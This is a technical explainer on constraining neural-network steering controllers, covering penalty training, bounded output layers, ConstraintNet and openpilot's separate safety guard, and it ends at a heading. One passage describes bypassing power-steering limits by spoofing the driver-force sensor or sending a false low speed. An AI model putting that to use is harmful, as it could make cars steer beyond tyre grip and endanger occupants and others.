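In *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018) trained steering networks on recorded driving and written safety rules at the same time. To make the recordings, they had a simple program drive ten tracks without other cars in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The program aimed for a fixed speed and position on the track, and the team recorded the car's camera view, sensor values and steering 17 times a second. The program always drove the same way in data set A, while the team randomly varied settings such as the target position for data set B.

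The rules apply near the edges of the track. The car's position runs from −1 at the right edge to +1 at the left. Let c be the direction of the front wheels relative to the road, with left positive. This is the car's heading relative to the road plus the steering angle. The rules require c to be positive when the position is below −0.75 and negative when it is above +0.75, so that the wheels point back towards the middle.

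Ghosh and colleagues also defined a danger metric, which adds up the size of c over all frames that break a rule. Three invented frames show how it works:

| Position | Heading | Steering angle | Wheel direction c | Added danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.80 | 1.0° left | 0.4° right | 0.6° left | 0.6 |
| −0.90 | 0.5° right | 0.8° left | 0.3° left | 0 |
| +0.70 | 1.5° left | 0.5° left | 2.0° left | 0 |

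The first row accounts for the entire total of 0.6, but the last row is the most dangerous. In that row, the example car's left side is 0.9 m from the edge of a 12 m wide track, and at 30 m/s it reaches the edge in about 0.6 seconds. No rule applies because the position is still below 0.75, and neither the rules nor the metric include speed. The threshold also suits a racetrack better than a road. In a 3.6 m lane, a car 1.8 m wide touches the marking at a position of 0.5, so a rule that starts at 0.75 applies only after the car has crossed the marking.

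To train on the recordings and the rules together, the team gave the network two outputs, called heads, on top of shared layers that process the history of sensor values. The data head also receives the camera images and learns to predict the recorded steering and acceleration. The logic head receives the sensor history and the data head's output, and makes its own estimate of the steering angle, which has to fit both the recordings and the rules. The combined loss is

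total loss = data loss + λ · logic loss

where λ sets the importance of the logic head's loss. The rules therefore affect the data head only indirectly, and a logic head that obeys them does not guarantee that the data head does.

The logic loss depends on how badly an angle breaks a rule. For a rule of the form "at most this angle", the software computes a degree of truth, 1 − (excess/range)², where the range is the full span of possible angles. If the front wheels can turn 34° each way, exceeding the permitted angle by 0.52°, the example car's entire steering limit at 30 m/s, still leaves the rule 99.99 percent true. A rule scored this way has little influence on small angles, so a motorway controller would need a range that shrinks with speed.

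On data set A, increasing λ lowered the data head's steering error and danger score, until λ became so large that training got worse, especially for the logic head. On data set B, increasing λ also lowered the data head's steering error, but too large a value raised the logic head's danger score.

These scores combine the network's steering with the positions in the recordings. The network never moved the car, so a low danger score is evidence only about places the recorded program visited. Likewise, if no training frame lies beyond 0.75, the software counts the rules as satisfied and the network learns nothing from them. Careful driving produces few such frames, so such rules work best with shifted views or other recordings of recovery.

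### Choosing the weight of a penalty

A single output is enough to show why the weight is hard to choose. Suppose the recorded steering-wheel angle for some view is 4°, but the limit is 1°. With a squared error and a squared penalty, the loss for an output y is

loss = (y − 4)² + λ · max(0, y − 1)²

Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives y = (4 + λ)/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty weight. The network outputs 2.5° with a weight of 1 and 1.03° with a weight of 100. No finite weight brings the output down to the 1° limit, because the penalty's slope is zero there, while the error relative to the label still favours a larger output.

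A linear penalty, λ · max(0, y − 1), keeps its full slope λ as the output y falls to the 1° limit. For a label of 4°, the squared error has a slope of magnitude 2 · (4 − 1) = 6 there, so a penalty weight of λ = 6 holds the output at exactly 1°. The necessary weight depends on the label, and a label of 10° would require 18. A real network also shares its parameters between all situations, so it can't adjust each output separately as this example does.

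Very large penalty weights can disrupt training. If the output starts at 4° with a squared penalty of weight 100, the slope is 600, and one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the output to −56°. The label then pulls the output back up until it crosses the limit and the penalty pushes it down again. A learning rate below about 0.01 prevents this but slows the rest of the network's learning. Ghosh and colleagues attribute their trouble with large weights to rules that became too strict to enforce, and overshooting may also have contributed.

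Training with several penalties at once is harder still. *PILOT* (2020), which combines a planning network with an optimiser, reports an attempt to train a comparison network with penalties for all its constraints at once. After many failures, the team introduced the constraints one by one and retuned the weights each time, which required expert knowledge of every constraint. The team also had to rescale the constraints because they had different units. Without rescaling, an excess of 1 m/s² and an excess of 1 m would both count as 1 in the loss, although they are not equally dangerous.

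Engineers can also add the steering limits from the car's own motion to the loss as penalties, and it is better to penalise excess lateral acceleration than excess angle. At 30 m/s, an output of 0.6° gives the example car a lateral acceleration of 3.5 m/s², which is 0.5 over the limit of 3. At 10 m/s, the same output gives 0.4 m/s² and incurs no penalty. The penalty needs no label, so engineers can also compute it on blurred or artificially shifted images for which they have no driver's steering. The network then learns the limit in a wider range of situations, but there is still no guarantee that it will respect the limit outside them.

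### Proximal steps and the obstacle test

Ghosh and colleagues' other training method makes penalties easier to handle by splitting each training step in two. Let w be the network's weights, η the learning rate and g(w) the amount by which the network breaks the rules.

1. Take an ordinary step on the data loss alone, which changes w to w′.
2. Choose the new weights that minimise ½ · ‖w − w′‖² + η · λ · g(w).

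The second operation, called a proximal step, looks for weights that break the rules less but stay close to w′. In the example with a label of 4° and a limit of 1°, suppose the output is the only weight and the squared penalty is multiplied by 100. The data loss leaves the output at 4°, and the proximal step then moves it to 1.14°, then to 1.03° in the next round. Ordinary training with the same learning rate moves the output to −56°. The target value is the same for both methods, so the proximal step makes training steadier but does not turn the penalty into a hard limit. In a real network, g usually has no simple formula, so the proximal step has to be approximated by backpropagation.

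Ghosh and colleagues first tried this on a small driving problem with ten states. States 0 to 4 form the left lane and states 5 to 9 the right lane, with an obstacle at state 2. In each state the car can go straight, right or left. The simulated driver chose the correct action 80 percent of the time and each wrong action 10 percent. Whenever the driver hit a kerb or the obstacle, the run restarted from state 0. The network received the state and output a probability for each action. The rule was never to turn left from the left lane or right from the right lane.

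Without the rule, the network copied the driver's mistakes and gave the left turn from state 0 a probability of about 0.1. With the rule and a weight of 1, the probability fell to 0.0093. If software drew its actions at random from these probabilities, it would turn into the kerb once in 10 decisions at that state without the rule and once in 107 with it. If it always took the most probable action, it would turn right with or without the rule. A larger weight would reduce the probability further, but not to zero, because the cross-entropy loss grows without limit as the probability of a recorded action approaches zero.

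This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a rule can override bad examples, but the rule covers only the kerbs. From state 1, the same driver drove straight into the obstacle 10 percent of the time, and the rule does not discourage the network from copying that.

The team then applied the proximal method to the TORCS recordings, using the same lane-edge rules. A network with ten hidden units received two seconds of sensor history, about 34 readings from each sensor, and output a steering angle. Training with the rules converged faster and to a lower steering error on both data sets. But Ghosh and colleagues say the recordings were not noisy enough to produce dangerous steering angles. The test therefore doesn't show that the rules prevent dangerous steering. Training was plausibly faster because the recorded steering already obeyed the rules, so near the lane edges the penalty pulled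 the network in the same direction as the labels.

### Risk as an additional training target

Networks that output a path can learn about danger from more general targets than a lane-edge rule. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, train a network called DRiF to predict a map of the risk around the car along with its path. There is no true risk value to learn from, so they train it on comparisons. For each recorded frame, software selects 300 points and ranks pairs of them. A place that the car and another vehicle would occupy at the same moment counts as riskier than one where their paths cross at different times. That in turn counts as riskier than a place that another vehicle will merely occupy. If point i is riskier than point j, the loss for their predicted risks r is

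max(0, γ − (rᵢ − rⱼ))

The loss is zero when the predictions are in the right order and at least γ apart. With γ = 1 and correctly ordered predictions of 0.6 and 0.3, the loss is 0.7.

DRiF drove the 220 routes of the simulator benchmark Bench2Drive. With four frames of history, it collided on 35 routes (15.9 percent), compared with 50 (22.7 percent) for the strongest existing model with the same history. With a single frame, DRiF did worse than the existing model, colliding on 56 routes compared with 45. Risk that depends on where other vehicles are going is probably hard to learn from one frame.

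Training on comparisons also produced a higher driving score (88.8 out of 100) than training on fixed risk scores (85.4), which did not improve on the existing model's 85.7. The overall effect of risk training is harder to judge. Without it, DRiF scored 62.4, far below the existing model, which also had no risk training. DRiF drops its perception tasks, such as detecting vehicles, halfway through training, and the risk task may partly make up for their absence. The team describes its risk labels as a simplified first test in CARLA.

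*WTR-Drive* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the network more specific training targets. For each of 32 candidate paths, the network learns to predict whether the path leads to a collision or comes too close to one in time, which object is involved, and when the danger first arises. On NAVSIM, a benchmark of short simulations in which other vehicles do not react, WTR-Drive scored 94.66 overall, against a published 93.70 for the model it extends. On a newer version of the benchmark, the overall score again rose slightly, but the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.40 to 98.25. Xing and colleagues state that their results do not isolate the effect of the risk training, which all the variants they compared include.

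In both systems, the risk predictions influence the path only through what the network has learned. Neither system uses them to reject a path while the car is driving, so the constraint remains soft.

### Output layers with a bounded range

A hard limit on the steering angle can be as simple as one function at the end of the network. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If z is the raw value from the last layer and δ_max the largest permitted angle, the output is

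δ = δ_max · tanh(z)

With a tanh output layer scaled to δ_max, no image or set of weights can produce a steering angle larger than δ_max. Costa Vianna and colleagues used such a layer to keep their network within the vehicle's physical steering range. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives another reason to prefer this layer to a penalty on excessive commands, which is that the penalty diverts training from its main goal, in that paper keeping the system stable. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) replaces tanh with Hardtanh, a function made of straight line segments, because it makes properties of the finished network easier to prove.

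A fixed range wide enough for parking protects very little on a motorway, so the speed-dependent limit from the bicycle model has to replace it:

δ = arctan(L · a_max / v²) · tanh(z)

At low speed, the mechanical limit of 34° replaces the first factor. With a_max at 3 m/s² and z at 1.2, the network steers 3.9° at 10 m/s and 0.43° at 30 m/s. In effect, tanh(z) is the share of the permitted lateral acceleration that the network uses. The 600 m bend requires half of that acceleration at 30 m/s, so z must be 0.55, but at 20 m/s the same bend requires only z = 0.23. The network therefore needs the speed as an input as well as in its last layer, or it will steer too much or too little when it takes the same bend at a different speed.

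The bicycle model is too simple when the car also brakes or accelerates hard, because turning and changing speed use the same tyre grip. *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (2024) computes the permitted range in advance for a simulated racing car. For each combination of speed and steering angle, the software increases the control input in one direction after another until the tyres would lose grip, and stores the largest permissible value. It then maps the network's output into the stored range. The stored limits are accurate only if the assumed friction is correct, and rain changes the friction.

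A bound on the angle still allows the steering to jump from full left to full right. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a network that output the steering-wheel angle 20 times a second and learned, in simulation, to swing the wheel from −450° to 450° between two outputs, a rate of 18,000° per second. The researchers changed the output to a steering rate, scaled to at most 700° per second. That limit is sensible for catching a skid but far too high for normal motorway driving. At 30 m/s, the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ allows the example car's steering wheel to turn at only 13° per second.

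*FastRLAP* (2023), a system that learns fast driving through practice, keeps the angle as the output and centres the tanh layer on the previous command instead. If a_prev is the previous command, x the network's new value and d the largest permitted change, the output is

a_prev + d · tanh((x − a_prev) / d)

For the example car at 30 m/s with ten outputs a second, the jerk limit gives d = 0.086°. If the car is in the 600 m bend at 0.258° and the network's raw value jumps to 0.60°, the layer outputs 0.344°. A raw value of 0.27° passes through almost unchanged. Because d comes from the speed-dependent jerk limit, the layer enforces that limit as a hard constraint.

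Bounds on the rate of change have a drawback in imitation learning, because the network needs the present steering angle as an input to choose a good change, and that input encourages copying. A network that outputs a rate can copy the present angle by outputting zero, which would be right for 280 of the 300 frames in the 30-second recording with one bend. The racing and skid-control systems were less exposed to this problem because they learned by reinforcement learning, which tests the network's own commands.

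### Saturation

Bounded layers can also make a network harder to train. The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(z), is 1 at z = 0 and 0.42 at z = 1, but only 0.001 at z = 4.15. Backpropagation multiplies the training signal by this slope, so when the output is close to its limit, almost no signal is left to move it back.

Suppose that during training at 30 m/s the network outputs z = 4.15, which is almost full left, on a straight road where the correct angle is zero. With errors in degrees and a learning rate of 0.1, z needs more than 9,000 training steps to fall to 1 if only this example corrects it. Clipping the output at the limit is worse in this respect, because the slope beyond the limit is exactly zero.

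*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes the same failure in a learning flight controller. In the unprotected version, the slope of the last layer fell to 0.001 or less and learning almost stopped. The paper attributes this to high learning rates and abrupt commands during exploration. Adding a loss term that penalised abrupt changes in the command kept the slope above 0.6 in one of the two networks and above 0.85 in the other. A steering network could be trained with the same penalty, although setting it too high would again reward copying the previous angle.

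Imitation learning can also push z towards infinity when a recorded steering angle exceeds the limit. If a driver swerved at 30 m/s with a steering angle of 0.8°, for example, the label is above the permitted 0.52°, and the squared error keeps falling as z grows. Engineers can avoid this by reducing such labels to, say, 95 percent of the limit, where the slope is still a tenth of its maximum. They should also check why the labels were so large, because the cause may be a recording error or an emergency in which the limit was too tight.

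### ConstraintNet and limits that move

A range centred on zero can't represent every limit. In a 600 m bend to the left at 30 m/s, the lane rule limits the example car, when centred in its lane, to steering angles between about 0.08° and 0.48°, which excludes driving straight on. Both ends of this interval shift as the car moves within its lane. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) presents ConstraintNet, a network designed for limits that change from one moment to the next.

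Software outside the network computes the safe interval and passes it to the network along with the sensor readings. The last layer, which has no trainable weights, converts two raw values, z₁ and z₂, into two positive shares that add up to 1. The output is the average of the interval's ends, weighted by these shares:

δ = p₁ · δ_low + p₂ · δ_high

p₂ = exp(z₂) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)), p₁ = 1 − p₂

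A weighted average of two endpoints with positive weights always lies between them, so the output stays in the interval whatever the network has learned. For a single steering angle, the layer is equivalent to a tanh layer with movable endpoints, because its output equals the middle of the interval plus half its width times tanh((z₂ − z₁)/2). The general version handles several outputs by averaging the corners of a shape, such as a polygon of permitted combinations of steering and acceleration.

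The network also has to receive the interval as an input to its earlier layers. With an interval from 0.08° to 0.48°, a share p₂ of 0.445 gives the correct output of 0.258°. If the upper end drops to 0.30°, the same share gives only 0.178°, and the car turns too little. Following the bend now requires a share of 0.81, which the network can compute only if it receives the new interval.

During training, the software picks a random interval around the driver's angle each time it uses a recorded frame. This teaches the network to output the same angle under different limits, as long as those limits allow it. Because the interval always includes the driver's angle, a frame in which the driver broke the safe limit would come with an interval wider than the safe one, so it is better to correct or remove such frames before training.

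An obstacle splits the safe angles into two intervals. With the trailer 40 m ahead at 30 m/s, the example car has to steer between 0.37° and 0.52° left or right. In *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, a doctoral thesis examined in 2023, Brosowsky suggests that the network predict an output for each permitted region and the probability that the region contains the right answer. The software uses the output from the more probable region. The software could still switch sides if the probabilities change as the car approaches the trailer. *ShardNet* (2026) builds separate permitted regions into the network's structure, but its tests used double integrators, simple textbook systems in which a force moves a mass. *BarrierNet* (2021) uses a differentiable barrier layer, so the constraint accounts for the car's predicted motion.

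### What ConstraintNet achieved in simulation

The thesis tested ConstraintNet on a controller that follows the car ahead, so the network's output was acceleration rather than steering. The permitted accelerations came from a formula for the distance at which a car can still avoid a rear-end collision. Brosowsky trained each type of network by reinforcement learning for a million steps, about 28 hours of simulated driving, and repeated this with six sets of starting weights. Each trained network then controlled the car in 100 test drives of up to five minutes, with a target gap of two seconds.

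| Network | Drives with a crash | Mean error in the time gap |
|---|---|---|
| No hard limit | 7% | 1.29 s |
| Output clipped to the safe interval after the network | 0% | 0.52 s |
| Clipping as the network's last layer | 0% | 0.82 s |
| ConstraintNet | 0% | 0.52 s |

All three networks with a hard limit also avoided crashes throughout training, while the network without one crashed in more than 60 percent of its drives at first. Much of its trouble came from its reward, in which safety was a soft constraint that competed with comfort. Without the comfort terms, its crash rate fell almost to zero, but it still crashed occasionally. The hard limits prevented crashes even with the comfort terms in place.

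A network with clipped output prevented crashes as well as ConstraintNet and followed the other car just as accurately. The computed interval provided the safety, and ConstraintNet's advantage was faster, more consistent learning. Brosowsky suggests that the clipped network learned more slowly because the clipping layer has zero slope outside the interval. A team that already has a trained steering network could therefore get the same protection by clipping its output to such an interval, without training a new network.

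The zero crash rate also depends on the simulator. Other cars could cut in, but they always did so beyond the minimum safe distance, and the network received their exact distance and speed. Drivers on real motorways cut in closer, and then even full braking may not prevent a collision. A steering version would similarly assume an exact lane line position, a known sideways speed and enough grip to steer back. The experiment supports the principle but does not show how often a steering version would keep a real car in its lane.

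### When the sensor values are wrong

A hard constraint guarantees that the network's output stays within a limit set from measurements. If those measurements are wrong, the output can satisfy the constraint while the car does something dangerous.

| Method | What holds even with wrong sensor values | Example at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | Nothing | A misleading image can produce any angle |
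| Fixed tanh layer | The angle stays below its fixed maximum | 34° is still possible |
| Speed-dependent tanh layer | The angle stays below the limit for the measured speed | Speed read as 15 m/s: up to 2.1°, or 12 m/s² in the simple model |
| Bound on the change per step | The angle cannot jump further than the permitted step | A steady error can still build up over many steps |
| ConstraintNet | The angle stays inside the supplied interval | A misplaced lane line shifts the whole interval |

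The speed-dependent layer needs only one measurement, speed, which the car can take from several wheels and compare with recent values. But if the speed reading fails and drops to zero while the car is moving fast, the layer will allow the full 34° of steering. The software should therefore use the highest plausible speed when its sources disagree.

ConstraintNet can make a perception error worse. If the lane software mistakes a straight road for the 600 m bend and supplies the interval from 0.08° to 0.48°, the network cannot output zero, even if it correctly recognises the road as straight. The smallest angle allowed, 0.08°, would take the example car from the centre of a 3.5 m lane to the lane line in 1.9 seconds. This is a reason to use only the symmetric limits when the lane estimate is uncertain, and to enforce a lane interval only when a second source confirms it.

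The guarantee also assumes that the computer computes the last layer correctly. If a hardware fault or a numerical overflow turns z into an invalid number, tanh returns an invalid number too, and the steering system receives no usable command. Because a limit built into the network runs on the same computer as the network, both can fail together.

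## Limiting the command from the car's own measurements

A limit that runs on its own processor, between the network's computer and the steering unit, keeps working when that computer fails. The simplest version receives the car's speed, the last command it passed on, and the driver's inputs (the pedals, the cancel button and the force on the steering wheel). It has no camera or map, so it cannot detect that the car is leaving its lane.

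### What happens to each command

The guard described here uses the limits derived earlier, 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ of lateral jerk. It works in five steps:

1. Validity check: reject the command if it is not a finite number, if its message is damaged or out of sequence, or if two measurements of the car's speed disagree.
2. Absolute limit: reduce the angle to the largest one that keeps the lateral acceleration at or below 3 m/s² at the present speed.
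3. Rate limit: move from the last angle passed on towards the new one, but by no more than the jerk limit allows.
4. Driver override: stop steering if the driver brakes or cancels, and reduce the steering force if the driver pushes against it.
5. Timeout: if no valid command has arrived for a set time, stop steering and sound an alarm.

The validity check has to come first because any comparison with an invalid number is false. Software that only tests whether the command is above the limit would therefore pass an invalid number to the steering unit.

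The rate limit has to apply to the change from the last angle the guard passed on. If it applied to the change from the network's previous output, it would restrict a jump to a wrong angle only once, and a second command for the same wrong angle would go through in full.

ROS's *Program Listing for File dispatch.hpp*, a page of code documentation for robot software, defines a steering message with a timeout of only 100 milliseconds. At motorway speed, the example car travels 3 m in that time. The message also has a field for the steering rate, and one of its values removes the rate limit, so the limit cannot protect against a fault in the computer that sends the message.

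### A jump from 0.10° to 2.0°

Suppose the example car is following a gentle left bend at 30 m/s with a steering angle of 0.10°, and the network's output then jumps to 2.0° and stays there. At 20 commands a second, the jerk limit allows a change of 0.043° per command.

| Time after the jump | Network's output | Guard's output | Lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 0.10° | 0.10° | 0.6 m/s² |
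| 0 s | 2.0° | 0.143° | 0.8 m/s² |
| 0.05 s | 2.0° | 0.186° | 1.1 m/s² |
| 0.20 s | 2.0° | 0.315° | 1.8 m/s² |
| 0.45 s and later | 2.0° | 0.52° | 3.0 m/s² |

Without the guard, an angle of 2.0° would require a lateral acceleration of 11.6 m/s², more than tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. A car centred in a 3.5 m lane would reach the lane line in about 0.4 seconds. With the guard, it takes just over a second, but the car still leaves its lane if nobody intervenes.

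The guard works much better against brief errors. If the network outputs 2.0° only once and then returns to 0.10°, the car steers 0.043° too far for a twentieth of a second, which gives it a sideways speed of about 1 cm/s.

The rate limit also slows the return from a longer error. Suppose the network recovers after half a second, when the guard's output has reached 0.52°. At the same rate, the angle takes almost another half second to get back to 0.10°. By then, the car has moved 0.57 m to the left and is drifting at 1.2 m/s. If the angle can return twice as fast as it rose, these figures fall to 0.28 m and 0.9 m/s. The jerk during the faster return still averages less than 5 m/s³ over half a second, the period Regulation 171 uses to measure it. A guard should therefore let the steering angle return faster than it builds up.

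### openpilot's separate safety code

openpilot runs its network on one computer and its guard on another, a small board called the panda that connects the first computer to the car's data bus. According to *opendbc*, the documentation of the software that contains the guard, the panda starts in a silent mode and cannot send anything until the software selects a safety mode for the car. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma.ai's blog, describes the next condition. The panda passes on control messages only after the driver has turned on cruise control, and it stops as soon as the driver cancels cruise control or presses the brake.

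The panda blocks a steering command that breaks a limit instead of correcting it. The software on the main computer has to keep its own commands within the limits, and the panda catches any that break them. In the worked example, the panda would discard the command for 2.0°, so the steering unit would receive no new angle.

An earlier version of comma.ai's tests for Ford cars, which accept a curvature as their steering command, gives specific limits. Two speed measurements must agree within 2 m/s, because the limits depend on speed. The steering message has other fields that could also steer the car, such as a sideways offset, and the panda blocks the message unless these are zero. The commanded curvature may not exceed 0.02 per metre, a bend with a radius of 50 m. Above 10 m/s, it must also stay within 0.002 per metre of the car's actual curvature, which the panda computes from speed and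 turn rate. Each command may raise the curvature by at most 0.0002 per metre at 5 m/s, a limit that falls to 0.0001 per metre at 25 m/s and above. The limit for returning towards straight ahead is up to 50 percent higher.

At 20 commands a second, these values translate as follows.

| Speed | Lateral acceleration at the maximum curvature | Fastest rise in lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.35 m/s³ |
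| 20 m/s | 8 m/s² | 1.0 m/s³ |
| 30 m/s | 18 m/s² | 1.8 m/s³ |

On a motorway, the maximum curvature gives no protection, so safety depends entirely on the limit on how fast the curvature can rise. Starting from straight ahead at 30 m/s, a car that steers as fast as these rules allow takes 1.4 seconds to move 0.85 m sideways, longer than under the 5 m/s³ limit. The same rules are too strict in town, where at 10 m/s the steering needs almost six seconds, or 57 m of road, to reach the curvature of a 50 m bend.

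comma.ai changed this approach in 2025. The release notes *openpilot 0.9.9* describe a new set of limits for cars that accept an angle, with the same maximum lateral acceleration and jerk at every speed. The company introduced it with support for Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y and announced that Ford, Nissan and newer Toyota RAV4 cars would follow. In 2026, *openpilot 0.11* reported that two groups of Toyota cars, including RAV4s, had moved to torque commands instead, to improve their steering.

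### Torque limits and the driver's hands

Many cars accept steering commands only as a torque, the twisting force that the motor adds to the steering. A guard can limit this torque and its rate of change, but the resulting steering angle also depends on speed, the tyres and the driver's hands.

openpilot's settings for General Motors cars allow a maximum of 300 units, equal to 3 newton metres. The torque can rise by 10 units per command and fall by 15. At about 33 commands a second, it takes 0.9 seconds to reach the maximum and 0.6 seconds to return to zero.

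The same settings make the motor yield to the driver. Resistance of up to 65 units has no effect, so a hand resting on the wheel does not disturb the steering. Each further unit lowers the maximum torque by four units, and at 140 units the motor may no longer push against the driver. That is 1.4 newton metres, about what it takes to lift 0.8 kg at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. The driver can therefore overpower the system with little effort, and it stays on to resume steering when the driver lets go.

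Angle commands make it harder for the driver to override the steering, because a motor that tries to hold an angle pushes back when the driver turns the wheel. The steering unit or the guard therefore has to detect the driver's force and stop holding the angle. Both designs rely on the sensor that measures this force. If that sensor fails, the brake and the cancel button still work, but a driver whose car is steering towards a barrier will probably grab the wheel first.

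Limiting the command also does not limit the car's response to it. The delay between a command and the car's response varies even between cars of the same model, according to *openpilot 0.9.9*, which added software to measure it on each car. In 2026, comma.ai added a test that commands small left and right movements on a straight road and compares them with the measured acceleration. A Tesla Model Y followed the commands closely, while a Kia EV6 could not turn its steering fast enough. *Safety* forbids modified versions of openpilot from weakening its checks for excessive actuation, meaning steering, braking or acceleration beyond what the system should ever produce. Checking the car's measured motion can catch faults even when the command stays within its limits.

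### Testing a guard

Such a guard makes only a few comparisons per command, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. *opendbc* requires tests that run every line of the safety code and automatic checks against MISRA C, a set of coding rules for safety-critical software.

A test can run a line of code without catching a mistake in it, so mutation testing inserts deliberate errors, such as changing "greater than" to "less than", and counts how many make a test fail. According to *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai replaced its mutation-testing tool with its own version, which cut the run time from 45 minutes to 30 seconds. The company also began testing only around each threshold instead of across whole ranges of values, which shortened the safety tests by 31 percent. For the example car at 30 m/s, this means checking that the guard passes 0.51°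 and blocks 0.52°, since the code handles every angle from 0.52° to 34° the same way.

The shortcut is sound for isolated comparisons but less certain when several conditions interact, for example when the speed changes while the driver resists and the last command was already at the limit. The tests also check the code only against the chosen numbers, so they cannot show that the numbers suit a real driver or that the steering motor does what the command specifies.

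### The power-steering unit's own limits

The power steering motor has about one horsepower, according to comma.ai, and can turn the wheel harder than a driver can resist. Manufacturers normally prevent this by building limits into the steering unit. Driver-assistance messages can request only a small torque, and the unit usually takes the car's speed into account. openpilot uses only these messages, so its guard adds to the manufacturer's limits.

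Some experimenters bypass the first layer. One method alters the signal from the sensor that measures the driver's force, so that the steering unit amplifies a force the driver did not apply. Another uses the parking mode found in many cars, which allows high torque at walking pace. To use this mode on a motorway, the software sends the steering unit a false speed of 5 mph (2.2 m/s).

At 30 m/s, the same steering angle produces 180 times as much lateral acceleration as at 5 mph. The unit therefore permits angles that are harmless in a car park but far beyond the tyres' grip on a motorway. comma.ai tested this by injecting faulty commands into a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, and the tester thought the car was going to flip. The company concluded that the steering can move too fast for even an attentive driver to react.

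This was an informal test on one car, and comma.ai published no measurements, but the bicycle model supports the conclusion. At 30 m/s, a front-wheel angle of 1.7° requires a lateral acceleration of 9.8 m/s², about the limit of tire grip on dry asphalt, while a parking system needs angles many times larger.

An outside guard could try to restore the missing limit by reading the steering-angle sensor on the data bus. However, comma.ai advises against relying on this because the manufacturer did not design that sensor for a safety-critical task, and it can fail or give wrong values. A steering unit can instead calculate its rate of movement from how it drives its own motor. A team building a learned controller should therefore find out which limits the steering unit enforces itself, and must never send it a false speed to get more torque.

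### Does safety depend on the neural network?

In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai claims that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". Users may therefore modify the driving model as they like, as long as they don't change the panda's code or the driver monitoring.

Because of this separation, comma.ai has been able to replace the driving model many times, and reduce the hand-written software that shapes its output, without needing new steering limits in the panda. Earlier versions predicted a path, and an optimiser turned it into a trajectory that the car could follow. *openpilot 0.10* explains that, for steering, comma.ai first moved this optimiser from the car into training and then replaced it there too. With *openpilot 0.11*, the company trained the driving model entirely in a simulator that is itself a neural network.

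The claim holds for how quickly the steering can go wrong, because the panda never passes a command beyond its limits, however bad the network is. But whether the car stays in its lane still depends on the network. The 0.142° surplus from the earlier training example is well within the 0.52° limit, yet it takes the example car to the lane marking in 1.5 seconds. *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in a catalogue of measures for dangerous traffic situations, accordingly rates the validity of lateral jerk as low for use while driving.

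comma.ai's answer is that the driver corrects such errors. The same post argues that doing nothing is always a safe option at Level 2. But in the 600 m bend, straight wheels take the car over the outer marking in about a second, so doing nothing is safe only if the driver is ready to steer.

openpilot checks the driver's attention with a camera and another neural network, which runs on the main computer and not on the panda. comma.ai's 2026 version learned to recognise phone use from labels that a larger AI model had generated. The steering limits do not depend on any network, but the evidence that somebody is there to use the time they provide does.

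Experiments can test how well drivers use that time. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a study in which researchers modified a Jeep Cherokee to simulate hands-free steering and examined whether drivers could control steering failures on a closed track at up to 110 km/h, about the example car's motorway speed. They fitted extra safety equipment so that the experimenter could keep control. Such a test measures reactions more directly than a calculation, but people who know they are in an experiment are probably more alert than drivers who have used a reliable system for months.

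The crash of a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 shows what can happen without that alertness. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's Autopilot system steered it out of its lane and into the area between the motorway and an exit, where it hit a barrier at about 71 mph (32 m/s). The driver, who died, had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. Acceleration and jerk limits don't block a movement that takes several seconds, because it is far too gentle. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 over the way Autopilot kept drivers engaged, it added warnings and checks on the driver rather than tightening the steering limits.

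### Blocking a swerve that the car needs

The guard also cannot distinguish a mistaken swerve from a necessary one. At 30 m/s, the example car needs 42 m to steer around the parked trailer within the acceleration and jerk limits. A car that quickly builds up 7 m/s² of lateral acceleration, which is possible on dry asphalt, needs about 25 m. If the trailer first comes into view between 25 and 42 m away, the guard prevents a manoeuvre that could have avoided the collision.

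Whether the guard is worthwhile depends on how often the network is wrong. Suppose the network commands a hard swerve by mistake once in 10,000 km, and a hard swerve is necessary once in a million km. The guard then blocks 100 mistaken swerves for each necessary one, and many of the mistaken ones would have put the car into the next lane in less than a second. At these invented rates, the guard is clearly worthwhile. If the network made such a mistake only once in ten million km, the guard would do more harm than good, but confirming so low a rate would take an enormous amount of driving.

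An attentive driver also reduces the loss, because the guard limits only the system and the driver can still turn the wheel as hard as necessary.

### When nobody is in the driver's seat

Three of the guard's five steps lose their purpose without a driver. No one is there to override the steering, or to take over when the guard stops it after an invalid command or a timeout.

Freezing the wheel and braking is not an adequate substitute. From 30 m/s, the example car needs 150 m to stop at a moderate 3 m/s². If the frozen angle is wrong by only 0.01°, the car drifts 0.73 m sideways while stopping, almost its entire margin in a 3.5 m lane. If the wheel returns to straight ahead in the 600 m bend, the car ends up almost 19 m off its path. A car without a driver therefore needs a second source of steering that can still sense the road, and a guard that can compare the command with the lane and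 the obstacles in it.

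## Correcting the command against the road and obstacles

A guard that also receives the positions of the lane lines and obstacles can enforce the lane and obstacle limits derived earlier. It then depends on a camera, a lidar or a map, and on a model that predicts how the car will move.

### Rules that override the network

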